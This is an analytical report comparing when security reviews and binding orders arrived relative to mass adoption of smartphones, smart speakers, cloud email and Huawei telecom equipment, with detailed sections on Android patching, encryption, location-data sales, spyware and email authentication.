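The public heard of the concerns later, when newspapers reported in March 2012 that Australia had excluded Huawei from its state-owned broadband network. On 8 October that year, the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives reported that equipment from Huawei and ZTE "could undermine core US national-security interests". The report was not binding, and the American law on removing the equipment came seven years and five months later, in March 2020. The British government first legally directed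 operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks in October 2022.

### The subtraction

The dates below cover only orders aimed at the technology or at the companies that make or run it, and assume that each Edison survey took place in January.

| Technology | Launch | Stated level of adoption | First published warning | First binding order | Review lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones (US) | June 2007 | More than a quarter of people aged 12 and over, January 2011 | July 2007 | HTC, July 2013 | July 2013 − January 2011 = 2 years 6 months |
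| Smart speakers (US) | July 2015 | More than a quarter of people aged 12 and over, January 2020 | July 2015 (worry); August 2017 (full attack) | Amazon, July 2023 | July 2023 − January 2020 = 3 years 6 months |
| Cloud email (Gmail, worldwide users) | April 2004 | 425 million users, June 2012 | April 2004 (privacy); June 2009 (security) | Google, October 2011 | October 2011 − June 2012 = −8 months |
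| Telecom equipment (Huawei in Britain) | 2005 (BT contract) | Installation across BT's network, from January 2007 | October 2012 (secret assessments by 2008) | Removal directions, October 2022 | October 2022 − January 2007 = 15 years 9 months |

The lags range from negative to nearly sixteen years, so the claim that security review came late does not hold equally for all four technologies. It holds most clearly for telecom equipment. The negative figure for cloud email should carry almost no weight, because June 2012 is only a month when Google announced a total, and the order dealt with one misuse of mail data.

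### Other levels, other reviews

Moving the adoption level or counting a different review changes most of these results.

| Choice | Subtraction | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones, more than half of people aged 12 and over | July 2013 − January 2013 | 6 months |
| Smartphones, two-thirds of adults | July 2013 − April 2015 | −1 year 9 months |
| Smartphones, a quarter, first general device-security law | January 2020 − January 2011 | 9 years |
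| Smart speakers, a quarter, first general device-security law | January 2020 − January 2020 | 0 |
| Smart speakers, half of internet households | July 2023 − August 2026 | −3 years 1 month |
| Cloud email, one billion Gmail users | October 2011 − February 2016 | −4 years 4 months |
| Cloud email, 425 million users, CISA's directive | December 2024 − June 2012 | 12 years 6 months |
| Telecom equipment, evaluation centre opens | December 2010 − January 2007 | 3 years 11 months |
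| Telecom equipment, several operators supplied | October 2022 − June 2013 | 9 years 4 months |

The gap between adoption and review depends heavily on which rules count as binding. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) required makers of internet-connected devices to include reasonable security features from 1 January 2020. It covers both phones and speakers, except devices already subject to federal security requirements. The law took effect nine years after a quarter of Americans had a smartphone, but at almost the same time as smart speakers reached that share.

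That zero makes the law look stronger than it is. A device that allows logins from outside the home network complies if each unit has its own factory password or if the owner must set up a new login before first use. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law. It could not have helped with the flaw that Barnes found, which already could not be fixed in the older speakers, and it does not limit how long a company may keep recordings. The order against Amazon is a better marker for this purpose, although it too dealt with privacy and not the speaker's resistance to attack.

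Whether we count people or households matters most for speakers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) gives 35% for February 2026, close to Edison's 39%. But the research firm Parks Associates found a speaker or smart display in half of American internet households, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). One person may buy the speaker for a home of four, so the gap is not surprising. For eavesdropping, households are arguably the better count, because a microphone in the kitchen can pick up everyone who talks there, including people who would tell a survey they don't own one. The Parks Associates figure appeared in August 2026, but households may have passed the halfway mark earlier, which would make the lag less negative than −3 years 1 month.

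For telecom equipment, the disputed point is whether a voluntary inspection counts. In 2010 the British government persuaded Huawei to pay for a centre where security-cleared British staff would test its products. The centre opened that December under a written agreement between the two. If that agreement counts as binding, the lag falls to just under four years.

There are good reasons not to count it. Operators could choose whether to use the centre, and three of the five with Huawei equipment did. Huawei employed the centre's staff, and began releasing the code needed for a full assessment only in March 2012, more than five years after BT started installing the equipment. The agreement gave the government some influence over Huawei, but nothing in it forced an operator to change its network. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, said that Huawei had kept to the agreement so far,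 but that senior Huawei staff had sometimes pushed to reduce the cost.

The length of each lag also doesn't show how much ownership grew in the meantime. In the Edison series, smartphone ownership rose from 31% to at least 53% in the two and a half years between the quarter mark and the HTC order. Smart speaker ownership rose only from 27% to 36% during its lag of three and a half years. If the cost of late repair grows with the number of devices, as advocates of early action argue, the shorter smartphone delay was probably the more expensive one.

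### Did nobody know, or did nobody act?

The first security warnings about the two consumer devices came well before mass adoption. Researchers broke into the iPhone within three weeks of its release, when hardly anyone owned one, and Barnes published the attack on the Echo when fewer than one American in five had a smart speaker. Collingridge's control dilemma predicts ignorance in the early years, but if that were the explanation, the first warnings should have come around or after mass adoption.

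For both smartphones and smart speakers, the first binding order happened to come five years and eleven months after the published attack (July 2007 to July 2013 for phones, August 2017 to July 2023 for speakers). Neither order concerned that attack. The FTC pursued HTC over HTC's own software, and the Amazon order concerned recordings that the company kept deliberately. The interval is therefore not the time regulators took to deal with a known flaw. They seem to have taken up these devices when a case fitted their legal powers.

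**Smartphones** support the view that warnings came early, but only partly support the claim that nobody with power acted. Apple could change every iPhone, and it acted within weeks. The regulator was slower, and the makers that drew its attention were not always the ones that had received the first warnings. Ignorance explains some of the delay, but not all of it. Nobody could have found the flaws in HTC's customised software before HTC wrote it. But according to The National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Settles HTC America Over Charges*, the FTC alleged that HTC ignored "well-known and commonly accepted secure programming practices". If that is right, HTC's engineers could have followed those practices without waiting for anyone to discover a flaw.

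**Smart speakers** fit the charge of inaction better, at least for recordings. In July 2015 the FTC's attorney stated the principle of collecting little and deleting quickly, which is close to what the 2023 order made one company do. The regulator's view of good practice had hardly changed in those eight years, but there had been no enforceable duty to follow it.

The FTC has a partial defence for the delay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* dates the alleged violations from May 2018, when Amazon began offering Alexa products aimed at children under 13. The children's privacy law that gave the government its strongest claim may not have applied in the same way before then. That accounts for the years up to 2018, but not for the four years between the 2019 complaint and the order.

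**Cloud email** is a mixed case. People objected from the first week, but mostly to advertising rather than to the risk that a thief could read their mail. A specific security warning came in 2009, and Google acted on it in seven months. As with the iPhone, the company that controlled the system could repair it quickly once it wanted to. The main evidence of inaction is the long absence of any order about mailbox security, which is weaker evidence if the providers were fixing most of what researchers reported.

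**Telecom equipment** is the strongest evidence that ignorance doesn't explain why adoption ran ahead of review. BT, an expert buyer, told the government about the potential contract two years before signing it. Officials had legal powers to make operators buy only approved products and to demand access to software code, among others. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, first told the parliamentary committee that there had been no means of blocking the contract. It later acknowledged that officials had known about these powers but judged the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using them too serious. Blocking the contract would have required the government to compensate BT.

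Patricia Hewitt, the minister responsible for trade, discussed the contract with BT in terms of competition. Officials knew about the security problem but did not raise it with her, although ministers could have settled it. The Intelligence and Security Committee said it was "shocked". The government later accepted that ministers should have known, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*.

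GCHQ answered this criticism by saying that BT had spent heavily on protective measures since 2004, such as monitoring Huawei equipment and limiting where it could sit in the network, and that the network had never been at risk. On that account, people did act, and only a legal obligation was missing. The committee was partly reassured. But GCHQ also said that nobody could search more than a million lines of code and be sure of having found everything. Waiting would therefore not have produced proof that the equipment was safe, and the government had to decide without it in both 2005 and 2022.

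All of these warnings look stronger in hindsight than they did at the time. In 2015, when about 90% of some 23,000 Echo reviews on Amazon's site gave it four or five stars, Liedtke reported fears that companies, governments and intruders would turn home microphones into wiretaps. A regulator who had acted on every such fear would have misdirected some effort, and nobody keeps a list of the warnings that proved unfounded. This excuse is weaker for the British officials than for the FTC, because the officials were dealing with a single contract that BT had brought to them.

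## Smartphones: protections added after mass adoption

Smartphones best support the view that security catches up after adoption. The main protections described below date from 2014 or later, when more than half of Americans aged 12 and over already owned a smartphone. Some of these protections reached phones that people had already bought, but many other phones never received them.

### Changing a phone after the sale

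A phone maker can change phones it has already sold by sending them new system software, which they normally accept only from the maker. Before sending an update, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Each phone holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. The phone computes its own fingerprint of the file it receives and rejects the update if the signature doesn't match. An attacker without the secret key therefore can't get the phone to install an altered update. Most phones also block a return to older versions, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known flaw.

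An update may fix a single flaw, or it may be a new version of the operating system that changes how every app gets access to the camera or the address book. Apple and Google can also influence software they didn't write, because they run the main app stores and can refuse to list apps that break a new rule.

Apple controls software updates for the iPhone, while several companies share the work on Android. Google writes the operating system, chip makers such as Qualcomm and MediaTek supply code for their chips, and phone makers such as Samsung adapt the result to each model. A fix can be delayed at any of these companies. Google has partly avoided this problem by updating some components directly. According to Google's March security bulletin (Android, 2026), devices with Android 10 or later may receive fixes through these "Google Play system updates".

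### Permissions

Early Android phones asked for all of an app's permissions at installation. The user saw a list of them, such as permission to send text messages, and could accept them all or cancel. Google did not review apps before listing them, so users' protection depended largely on this screen.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether Android's permission warnings worked. They surveyed 308 Android users online in September 2011 and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory the next month. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The samples were small, and the researchers recruited them through advertisements, but two quite different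 methods gave the same figure for attention.

The permission system was also confusing. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. One quiz question concerned the camera permission, which covers taking new pictures. The researchers later discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without any permission, so even a user who read every warning carefully would have got this wrong.

A fifth of the laboratory group could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect others by writing reviews, so they did not consider the permission screen a complete failure.

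Google changed the design in Android 6.0, released in October 2015. Apps now had to ask for sensitive permissions when they first needed them, and a user could refuse microphone access and keep the app. At first the rule applied only to apps built for the new version, so developers could avoid it by building for an older one. Google closed this gap in 2018, when it began requiring new apps and updates in its store to target recent versions of Android. Without control of the store, it would have had to persuade each developer separately.

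In a study published in 2017, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 Android users for six weeks and found that they refused about one in six of the requests made through the new prompts. The users may not have understood the requests much better than the 2011 participants did, but a mistaken answer now exposed one kind of data rather than everything on the list.

### Monthly patches

In July 2015 Joshua Drake, a researcher at the security firm Zimperium, announced serious flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that processes video. An attacker who knew someone's phone number could exploit them by sending a specially made video message, and on many phones the attack could work before the owner opened it. Zimperium estimated that 95% of Android devices, about 950 million, were vulnerable. Google had accepted Drake's fixes soon after he reported the flaws that spring, but it had no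 way to install them on other companies' phones.

In August 2015 Google and Samsung promised monthly security updates. In its review of 2016, Google reported that 735 million devices had received a security update that year, but that about half of the devices in use at the end of the year had not received one in the previous twelve months.

The promise was voluntary, and Google has since loosened it. July 2025 was the first month in a decade without Android patches, according to SecurityWeek's *July 2025 Breaks a Decade of Monthly Android Patches* (2025). Google told business customers in Android Enterprise's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025) that it would now release full sets of fixes in March, June, September and December, with only urgent ones in between. Google argued that this would not raise the risk from less critical flaws and would reduce the disruption to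 phone makers.

The schedule has not held very well. *Android Security Patch Levels* (2026) lists 180 flaws fixed in September 2026, 25 in October and 215 in November, which was supposed to be a light month. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reported that one of the November flaws let an attacker run code on a phone without the owner doing anything. Google's public bulletins for July and August 2026 contained no details, so outsiders could not use them to check what Google had fixed.

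### Encryption by default

Encryption makes the contents of a lost or seized phone unreadable without the owner's passcode. In September 2014, Apple released iOS 8, which tied most of the data on an iPhone to the passcode so that Apple could no longer extract it. The change came as a software update that also reached models first sold in 2011.

Google announced the same default for Android in 2014 but withdrew the requirement within months because encryption slowed phones without special hardware for it. Android 6.0 required it only on new phones that were fast enough. Google then developed Adiantum, an encryption method about five times as fast on cheap processors, and in 2019 Android 10 required encryption on every new phone. This resembles Parson's account of car exhausts, in which engineers make the remedy cheaper while the regulator waits. The change took five years, and the final rule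 exempted older unencrypted phones.

Complaints from the police provide some evidence that encryption works, since even the well-funded FBI has been unable to open some devices that it had legal authority to search. It put the number at nearly 7,800 for the 2017 fiscal year, but admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted, and the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Encryption does little, however, against a malicious program already running on an unlocked phone.

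### Apple's tracking rule

Since iOS 14.5, released in April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the app can't read the advertising identifier, a random code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Before that, tracking was the default, and users who objected had to find a setting.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, estimated that Apple's changes would cost its advertising business about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Meta was campaigning against the rule, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but it gave the estimate to investors, who would have objected to an inflated figure.

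The effects on apps were more mixed. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. The rule stopped apps from collecting the identifier without permission, but the average number of tracking libraries (ready-made code that sends data to advertising and analytics companies) stayed roughly the same. Many apps still collected details such as the phone's model and settings, which can be combined to recognise a device. A few apps used such details to derive a shared identifier, against Apple's policy. Apple could block the original identifier in the operating system, but it could enforce the rest of the rule only by checking what developers did.

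The control that lets a company protect a billion users with one update also lets it write rules in its own favour. Apple exempted some of its own tracking from the rule. France's competition authority fined it €150 million in March 2025, finding that the way it had applied the rule was unfair to smaller publishers.

### Phones that stop receiving updates

Google stopped patching Android 13 in March 2026, about three and a half years after its release. heise's *Android 13* (2026) estimated that 417 million devices were still using it. By October, 43.6% of active Android devices ran Android 13 or older, according to figures reported in Sharma's *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (2026), while Google's fixes that month covered only Android 14 and later. Based on heise's total of more than three billion Android devices, at least 1.3 billion phones and tablets were not getting fixes for the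 core of the system. The newest version, Android 17, had reached 1% of devices four months after its release. Apple reported in June 2025 that 82% of iPhones ran the current version of iOS, then nine months old.

These owners still get some protection, because Google can update its apps and certain system components directly. But only 17 of the 215 flaws that Google fixed in November 2026, about 8%, had fixes that could arrive this way. The 17 included one of the most dangerous, so the percentage somewhat understates the value of direct updates.

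Phones that still receive updates often receive them late. Arntz (2026), in *Google issues Android security updates*, noted that Samsung patches some models, including the Galaxy S22 series, only every three months. Flaws in chip makers' code are a particular problem because each one typically affects hundreds or thousands of phone models. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024) found that 41% of the chip flaws affecting the phones it covered never appeared in any update log. The rest appeared a median of 71 days after the flaw was published. Some phone makers may have fixed flaws without listing them, but *Keep Me Updated* (2024) found similar delays in the graphics code that phones load into every app. About 82% of the more than 13,000 Android system images it examined contained outdated versions of this code, some more than three years out of date.

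The number of companies involved probably explains most of the delay, but delays also occur on Google's own Pixel phones. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) traced fixes from Linux, the open-source system on which Android is built, to the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. In the eight cases where a fix arrived during the study, it took a median of 181 days. Among fixes that reached Google's shared Android version of the Linux code, the median was about three weeks, which suggests that a good part of the wait came afterwards. Eight cases is a small sample, and the researchers chose flaws that they had shown to be exploitable.

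The wait matters because Linux fixes are public, so attackers can study them to find flaws in phones that don't yet have them. Shehada and Qian found that AI agents could turn such fixes into working attacks in a median of about 14 hours. Only three of the 17 flaws the agents exploited appeared in Google's security bulletins.

### The trade in location data

A phone's location reaches outsiders through its mobile carrier and its apps, and software updates do little to prevent either. The carrier knows roughly where the phone is because it has to connect calls. Apps get the location from the phone's sensors, and many pass it on through advertising. When an app has space for an advertisement, an automated auction may send the phone's location and identifier to dozens of bidders, and those that lose can still keep the data.

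Government agencies buy phone location data. Cox (2026) obtained an internal document showing that the American border agency had used advertising data to track phones (*CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements*). The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police need a warrant to get location records from a carrier, but the FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data from other companies (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026). The federal firearms agency cancelled a contract for a phone-tracking tool in June after lawmakers objected (ABC News, *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns*, 2026). Nobody outside the agencies knows the scale of the purchases, and Sherman (2026) wants Congress to make the agencies disclose it (*Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's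 Data-Buying Transparency?*).

Apple's tracking rule helps because location records are harder to link to a person without the advertising identifier. But an app with permission to see a phone's location can still send it elsewhere, and a record of where the phone is at night and during the working day will identify most owners even without the identifier.

Phone updates cannot control what carriers do with customers' location data. Newspapers revealed in 2018 that American carriers had been selling access to it, and the FCC fined them in 2024. AT&T and Verizon challenged their fines, and in June 2026, eight years after the practice was revealed, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, according to Techdirt's *location data* archive.

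### Commercial spyware

Some companies sell governments software that takes over a phone and gives the operator access to its messages, microphone and camera. The best known is Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found with high confidence that Pegasus was used in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. At least 14 people in Serbia, possibly including Đokić, were targets of advanced spyware that year.

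Attacks of this kind no longer target only activists and politicians. Smalley (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* that the security firm iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers who used its free checks. About three-quarters of its detections involved Coruna or DarkSword, two iPhone attack kits used by criminals. Thieves used Coruna, which came from a defence contractor, to take cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices. The victims only had to visit a malicious website, much as in the first published attack on the iPhone in 2007.

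iVerify sells protection against spyware, and people who check their phones may have a reason to worry, so the rate for all phones could be considerably lower. Company phones had a rate of 0.7 per 1,000, about a third less, which iVerify attributed partly to employers enforcing updates. If that is right, updates help but leave most of the problem in place.

App store checks also fail sometimes. In November 2026, *UltraMob* (2026), by the Italian digital rights association Osservatorio Nessuno, described spyware for Android and iPhone that its operators spread through phishing pages, several of them named after mobile carriers. The iPhone version, disguised as a support app, was on Apple's App Store when the association found it. Apple removed it after six months, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026).

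### When the law arrived

Apart from the order against HTC in 2013, every law in the table below took effect after the main retrofits.

| Measure | In force | Main requirement | Phones already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against HTC | July 2013 | Patch the flaws, run a security programme, and have outside assessments every two years for 20 years | Covered, but only HTC's |
| Britain's product security law | April 2024 | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a published minimum period for security updates | Not covered |
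| EU rules on phone updates | June 2025 | Free updates for at least five years after a maker stops selling a model | Not covered if sold to the trade earlier |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are using | Covered, but the duty is to report |

In the HTC case, the FTC alleged that flaws in software HTC had added to its phones let malicious apps record audio and send text messages without the permission Android normally required. Google's permission rules could not protect people whose phone maker had installed software that let apps bypass them.

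Britain's law lets a maker choose how long to promise updates, with no minimum, as long as it publishes the end date. The idea is that buyers will compare dates, but the Felt study is a reason to doubt that many will.

The EU rules go further and probably do the most for future owners. Five years from the end of sales is much longer than the three and a half years for which Google supported Android 13. But the wording covers the updates that a maker provides, so a maker might argue that it need not provide any.

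The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all connected products. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out its reporting deadlines. A maker that learns attackers are using a flaw must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The authorities will therefore hear about flaws that makers could once keep to themselves. The Act's duties to design products securely and keep fixing them apply to products that makers put on the market from December 2027 on.

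### Who the repairs could reach

Repairs worked when one company could change the phones and had a reason to. Apple met both conditions for encryption, and Google met them for permissions once it used its store to make developers comply. Google also had a fix for the Stagefright flaw but could not install it on phones made by other companies. Many phone makers could install it but had little reason to, because they had already been paid for the phones. Liability might have given them a reason, as it did for American banks and their cash machines, but no law made them bear the cost of an attack on an unpatched phone.

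Owners of the roughly 1.3 billion devices outside Google's support can now fix the problem only by buying new ones. At an assumed $100 each, that would cost about $130 billion, though this overstates the cost of late repair because people would soon replace many of these devices anyway. An update costs its maker almost nothing per phone, but owners have to pay for a replacement, and people tend to keep old phones because they can't easily afford new ones.

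Many of the people targeted with Pegasus, however, have recent phones with every update installed, and their attackers are willing to pay for flaws that the phone's maker doesn't know about. For these people, faster patches can only shorten the time each attack works and make the next one more expensive.

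## Cloud email: securing an open standard and depending on a few providers

Apple and Google could improve phones after the sale because they controlled the software or the app store. No company has that control over email, because providers exchange mail using a public standard that hundreds of thousands of servers follow. A server that stopped following it could no longer exchange mail with the others, so the standard is locked in. Many organisations have also moved their mailboxes to Google or Microsoft, and they find it hard to leave for reasons that have little to do with the standard.

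### How a message travels

Suppose Anna, whose address is anna@example.org, writes to ben@example.com.

1. Anna's mail program passes the message to her provider's server.
2. That server looks up example.com in the internet's public directory, where an entry called an MX record names the server that accepts Ben's mail.
3. Anna's server connects to Ben's, gives the addresses of the sender and the recipient, and sends the text.
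4. Ben's provider stores the message, and Ben reads it in a browser or a mail program.

The standard for the third step is SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), which dates from 1982. Ben's server accepted whatever sender address it received, so anyone could send mail as Anna, and the text crossed the network unencrypted. The design was reasonable for the early internet's small, trusting community. Servers also relayed mail for one another, so the machine that delivered Anna's message often had no connection with example.org, and a strict check on the sending machine would have blocked legitimate mail.

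By the time spam and fraud had become serious, a provider that refused mail without the newest protections would have cut its customers off from everyone who hadn't upgraded. Each new protection therefore had to be optional at first.

### Encryption between servers

STARTTLS, an extension from 1999, lets two mail servers agree to encrypt their connection. The receiving server lists the features it supports. If STARTTLS is on the list, the sending server requests it, the two exchange keys, and the message travels encrypted. If it isn't, the sending server normally delivers the message as plain text. An attacker who controls part of the route can exploit this by deleting STARTTLS from the list. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), a study based on internet-wide scans of mail servers, pointed out that users can't tell whether their messages were encrypted in transit.

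Providers had little reason to hurry to encrypt mail until June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents described mass collection of internet traffic, and a story based on them that October reported taps on the links Google and Yahoo each used between their own data centres. In June 2014 Google said that 40 to 50% of the mail between Gmail and other providers still travelled unencrypted, and it began publishing figures for individual providers, which embarrassed those that were slow to encrypt.

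Zakir Durumeric and colleagues measured the results in 2015, using more than a year of Gmail's connections with other servers. By that spring, about 60% of the mail arriving at Gmail and 80% of the mail leaving it was encrypted. The largest providers all used encryption, but it was set up correctly on only 35% of some 700,000 smaller servers. In seven countries, more than 20% of the messages sent to Gmail arrived as plain text because something on the route had interfered with STARTTLS. Some of that interference may have come from badly designed firewalls rather than spies. *SoK* (2018), a review of attempts to secure email, cites this result and another team's conclusion that email had "no protection against active network-based attacks".

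Google has since reported encryption rates well above 90% in both directions, so someone who only listens to the traffic between large providers now learns little from it. Protection against an attacker who tampers with the connection is much less common. A newer extension, MTA-STS, lets a domain tell senders not to deliver its mail unencrypted. Google adopted it for Gmail in 2019, but few other domains have.

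### Checking the sender

Three retrofits deal with forged senders, and all of them use the public directory:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of example.org publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the machine connecting to it is on the list.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message with a secret key. The receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the owner has published.
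- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the address that the reader sees. The owner also publishes a request telling receivers to do nothing about mail that fails, to treat it as suspicious, or to reject it.

DMARC matters because a message carries two sender addresses. The servers exchange one during delivery, and the other appears at the top of the message. A forger could pass SPF with their own domain and still put Anna's address where Ben would see it. DMARC requires the visible domain to match the one that SPF or DKIM has verified.

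The checks also block some legitimate mail. A forwarding server isn't on the original sender's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer to a message breaks the DKIM signature. In April 2014, when Yahoo asked receivers to reject mail that failed the checks, many messages that its users posted to mailing lists bounced.

A domain owner who adopts these checks mainly protects other people from forged mail, so adoption was slow without pressure, especially for DMARC. The studies below counted different sets of domains, so small differences between their results mean little.

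| Study | Domains counted | With SPF | With DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues, 2015 | Top million websites' domains that accept mail | 47% | 1.1% |
| *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), data from 2017 | Top million websites' domains that accept mail | 53.8% | 5.4% |
| *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) | 12 million domains | 56.5% | Not counted |
| EasyDMARC, 2025 | 1.8 million domains used for email | Not counted | 47.7% |

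EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, put DMARC adoption at 27.2% in 2023. Most of the rise since then probably comes from the large mailbox providers' new rules. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google's threshold is about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. In May 2025 Microsoft set the same threshold for its consumer services, such as Outlook.com. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%.

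No law required these rules. They worked because so many recipients use Google, Yahoo or Microsoft that other senders had a financial reason to comply. Suppose a shop sends a newsletter to 100,000 people, earns one cent per recipient, and would have to spend $2,000 to set up the three checks. If providers with 40% of the recipients reject unauthenticated mail, the shop loses $400 per mailing until it sets up the checks, so they pay for themselves after five mailings. If the only provider to require them has 1% of the recipients, the shop loses $10 per mailing, and the checks take 200 mailings to pay for themselves. The second case resembles the position of networks that gain nothing by being first to adopt a secure protocol.

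The rules require little, however. A bulk sender complies even if its DMARC policy tells receivers to do nothing about failing mail, and in 2025 fewer than one in ten of the domains that EasyDMARC counted had a policy of rejecting it. According to *Lazy Gatekeepers*, about a third of domains let more than 100,000 internet addresses send their mail, often because their SPF lists include the whole range of a shared provider. None of the three checks helps when a fraudster registers a similar-looking domain or breaks into a genuine account.

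### Why the provider can still read the mail

STARTTLS protects a message between servers, but each provider decrypts what it receives. End-to-end encryption would stop the providers from reading the message. Anna's program would encrypt the text with Ben's public key, and only Ben's secret key could decrypt it. Software for this has existed since 1991, when Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), but 24 years later *No Need for Black Chambers* called its adoption "marginal".

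PGP was difficult to use. In an experiment Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar published in 1999, 12 people had 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message. Four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Better design could have solved part of this problem, but Anna would still have to get Ben's key and be sure it was really his. PGP users tried to do this by vouching for one another's keys. *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016) tested the addresses attached to those keys and found about 890,000 dead and 1.1 million working. A stranger who looked up a key therefore had a good chance of finding one for an abandoned mailbox.

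Even with perfect software, end-to-end encrypted email would have drawbacks that most people don't want to accept. A provider that can't read the mail can't search its contents or use them to filter spam, and a user who loses the key loses the archive. Encryption also doesn't help a user until her correspondents have keys too. WhatsApp avoided this problem in 2016 by turning on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users through its own app. No single company can do the same for email, because email runs on an open standard that lets a Gmail user write to anyone. Google offers some business customers a version of Gmail in which it doesn't hold the keys, but it is optional, and most people use the default.

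### Who holds the mailboxes

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (2021), by Enze Liu and colleagues, is the standard study of who handles email. MX records don't always show who runs a mail server, because a company may use its own name for a server that Google runs, so the researchers also examined the servers' security certificates and greetings. They found that Google and Microsoft handled mail for more than a third of popular domains, that their share had grown over the previous four years, and that fewer organisations were running their own mail servers. An earlier, simpler count, *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020), used only MX records and found that about 24% of domains pointed to one of the two companies.

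These studies count domains, so they give a one-person business the same weight as a government department. Concentration may well be higher among individual accounts. *Dead Letters to Alice* estimates that Google, Microsoft and the German company United Internet ran at least 46% of the working accounts of PGP users, who had tried to keep their providers from reading their mail.

*Heads in the Clouds* (2021), which followed universities' move to the cloud from 2015 to 2021, noted that the large providers' strict filters sometimes reject legitimate mail, so a university that outsources its email may also be handing over the choice of which messages reach its staff and students. Anyone who runs a small server has to satisfy the same filters. This is one way in which fixing the standard has favoured large providers, because an organisation whose mail keeps landing in spam folders can solve the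 problem by switching to Google.

The latest upgrade to email encryption shows how much now depends on individual companies. An eavesdropper can store encrypted mail today and hope to decrypt it with a future quantum computer. "Hybrid" encryption protects against this by combining an ordinary method of exchanging keys with one designed to resist quantum computers. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) found that Google's main mail server supports it, but found no support at Microsoft in any of its snapshots. Some domains use Google for their main server and Microsoft for the backup, so their protection depends on which one accepts a message. When Google upgraded, every customer on that server gained the protection without doing anything, while Microsoft's customers have to wait for Microsoft to add it.

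### The stolen signing key

In May 2023 a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government began reading mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for organisations. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts, describes how the group gained access.

After a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small signed file that the mail server accepts as proof of who the user is, so the user doesn't have to enter a password for every message. Anyone with the signing key can make tokens for other people. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, and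 it had no system to warn staff that a key was old.

A consumer key should still not have given access to government mail. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that distinguished them, so Exchange Online accepted tokens signed with the wrong kind of key. With the stolen key, this flaw gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

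The hackers entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the intrusion in June, before Microsoft had noticed it, using a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which closed that route for every customer at once, but nobody could retrieve the copied emails.

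The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, soon realised that this was inaccurate, and corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked.

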